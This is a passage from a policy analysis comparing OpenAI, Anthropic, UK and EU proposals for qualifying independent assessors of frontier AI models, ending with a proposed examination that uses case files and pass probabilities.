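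OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal law six weeks earlier. Under the blueprint, every large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complied with the safety requirements, including the developer's own safety framework. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI, the federal testing centre.

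The technical assessments would first cover how much AI is speeding up its own development, powerful models that a company uses only internally, and security and monitoring. CAISI would write the standards and certify the assessors, and could give grants to new assessors. It would also test the most capable models itself before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

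The law would require developers to use certified assessors for the technical work, so CAISI's certificate would be much like a licence to do it. The blueprint does not clearly extend this requirement to the yearly auditors.

The certificate probably would not test judgement. For example, developers would supply measurements of progress towards self-improving AI, and assessors would evaluate them with methods from CAISI. An assessor could learn to apply a method very well without being able to tell when it no longer works. CAISI could prevent this by asking applicants to criticise a method as well as apply it, though OpenAI leaves such details open.

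The Institute for Security and Technology is more concerned about where the methods would come from. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with developers and others. The institute accepts that some of this is unavoidable because the companies have much of the expertise. But it argues that whoever defines a benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous", so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. It suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

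The institute also questions whether the government should certify private assessors. Certification schemes such as FedRAMP, which covers cloud services for federal agencies, help when there are too many assessments for officials to do. Because there are only about five developers, a government team might be quicker to set up, and it would not depend on the developers' fees. The institute concedes that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which would favour a mix of public and private assessors.

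The grants are probably the most useful part of the blueprint for small research groups. They could pay for secure computers and the months of preparation before a first assessment. But groups that depend on CAISI for money may be reluctant to challenge its methods.

### Anthropic's ratings and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would require every large developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the developer's evidence and reasoning, and state whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including criticism of the developer's conduct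 during the review.

This describes the right task, since the evaluator must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic is less definite about who would qualify. It suggests that governments explore licensing, but also mentions published standards, a rating system, or case-by-case review of evaluators' qualifications by an agency.

The ratings are the most original part. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. As in Gujarat, random assignment would stop developers from choosing the least demanding evaluator. The agency would also be judging evaluators on work they had done, which a written application can't show.

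However, the agency would need to see more than the public reasoning. A rating based on the redacted text of METR's October assessment would have missed some of METR's best work, or some of its mistakes. New evaluators would have no published reviews and therefore no rating. The agency could let them build a record by reviewing old risk reports, which would cost little and expose no secrets.

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared testing AI models to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's plan, because Amodei wants a federal agency with the power from the start to block a release.

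Amodei (2026) followed this in November with five principles for legislation, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two concern outside assessors. One covers testing and auditing, and the other covers embedded evaluators, like the METR staff now working inside Anthropic. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the wider plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

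Embedding gives a skilled evaluator much better evidence. Someone inside the company can see the tests it abandoned as well as those it reported, and can ask the person who ran the abandoned tests why they were dropped. But embedding doesn't show that the evaluator is skilled, and in the current voluntary arrangement Anthropic decides whom to let in. People who spend months in an office also tend to befriend their colleagues and adopt their assumptions. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at the developer would help, though both are difficult with so few qualified people.

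### Britain's roadmap and the EU's code

In September 2025, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which compares the ways of qualifying assessors more directly. The roadmap covers the whole market for checking AI systems, of which frontier models are a small part.

The department considered whether to support certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, or accrediting firms, which is UKAS's usual work. It chose to begin with professionals because certifying a process or accrediting a firm requires a settled standard, and much of AI assurance does not have one yet. If the government had picked a process too early, it might have officially approved a method that was soon out of date.

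Certified professionals can keep learning as methods change, and can take their credentials to a small research group as easily as to a large firm. Certifying individuals is therefore less likely to favour big companies than accrediting firms is, provided that the fees and entry requirements are reasonable.

As modest first steps, the government planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, which would lay the groundwork for a later certificate or register. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance. A code of ethics can require assessors to admit the limits of a test, but they won't know those limits unless they understand elicitation.

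Britain now has PECB's accredited certificate for auditors of AI management systems, but PECB could examine candidates on an existing international standard. There is no such standard for capability evaluation, so the hardest part of the roadmap's approach would be agreeing on what a frontier evaluator must be able to do.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, leaves more to the developer. Developers that sign its safety chapter must normally have independent outside evaluators test a model that poses systemic risks. A qualified evaluator has significant expertise in the risk concerned, is skilled and experienced at evaluating models, keeps information secure and has agreed to protect commercial secrets. The first two requirements describe the necessary skill quite well, but the code sets up no examination or register, so the developer initially decides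 who meets them. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception would be easier to use for a developer that defines "suitable" very narrowly.

### Testing an evaluator's judgement directly

None of these plans specifies an examination in judging capability evidence. Brundage and colleagues come closest, proposing to compare the conclusions that different auditors draw from the same evidence. Agreement is useful, but auditors who trained together may agree because they all miss the same flaw, in which case an auditor who disagrees may be the better qualified one.

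An accrediting body could instead give candidates case files with known answers. Each file would contain a developer's threshold, test procedure, scores and conclusion. The evidence would support the conclusion in half the files and fail to support it in the rest because of weak elicitation, unsuitable tasks or a misleading survey question. The answers could come from past determinations that later tests confirmed or overturned, such as one about a model whose score an outside team raised from 38% to 57%.

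Suppose there are ten files and the pass mark is eight. The chance of passing depends on how often a candidate judges a file correctly:

| Share of files the candidate judges correctly, on average | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 93% |

A test of ten files would therefore separate experts from guessers fairly well, but one in six candidates who are only slightly better than chance would pass. Requiring written reasons would make it easy to spot candidates who reject a sound file, or who reject a bad one for the wrong reason.

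A two-person research group could afford to take such an examination, and it wouldn't tie anyone to a particular benchmark. The examiners would need new files regularly, since candidates would share the old ones and models would fail tests in new ways. They would also need developers to release enough detail about past mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An examination made only from cases that companies were happy to share could have that effect.
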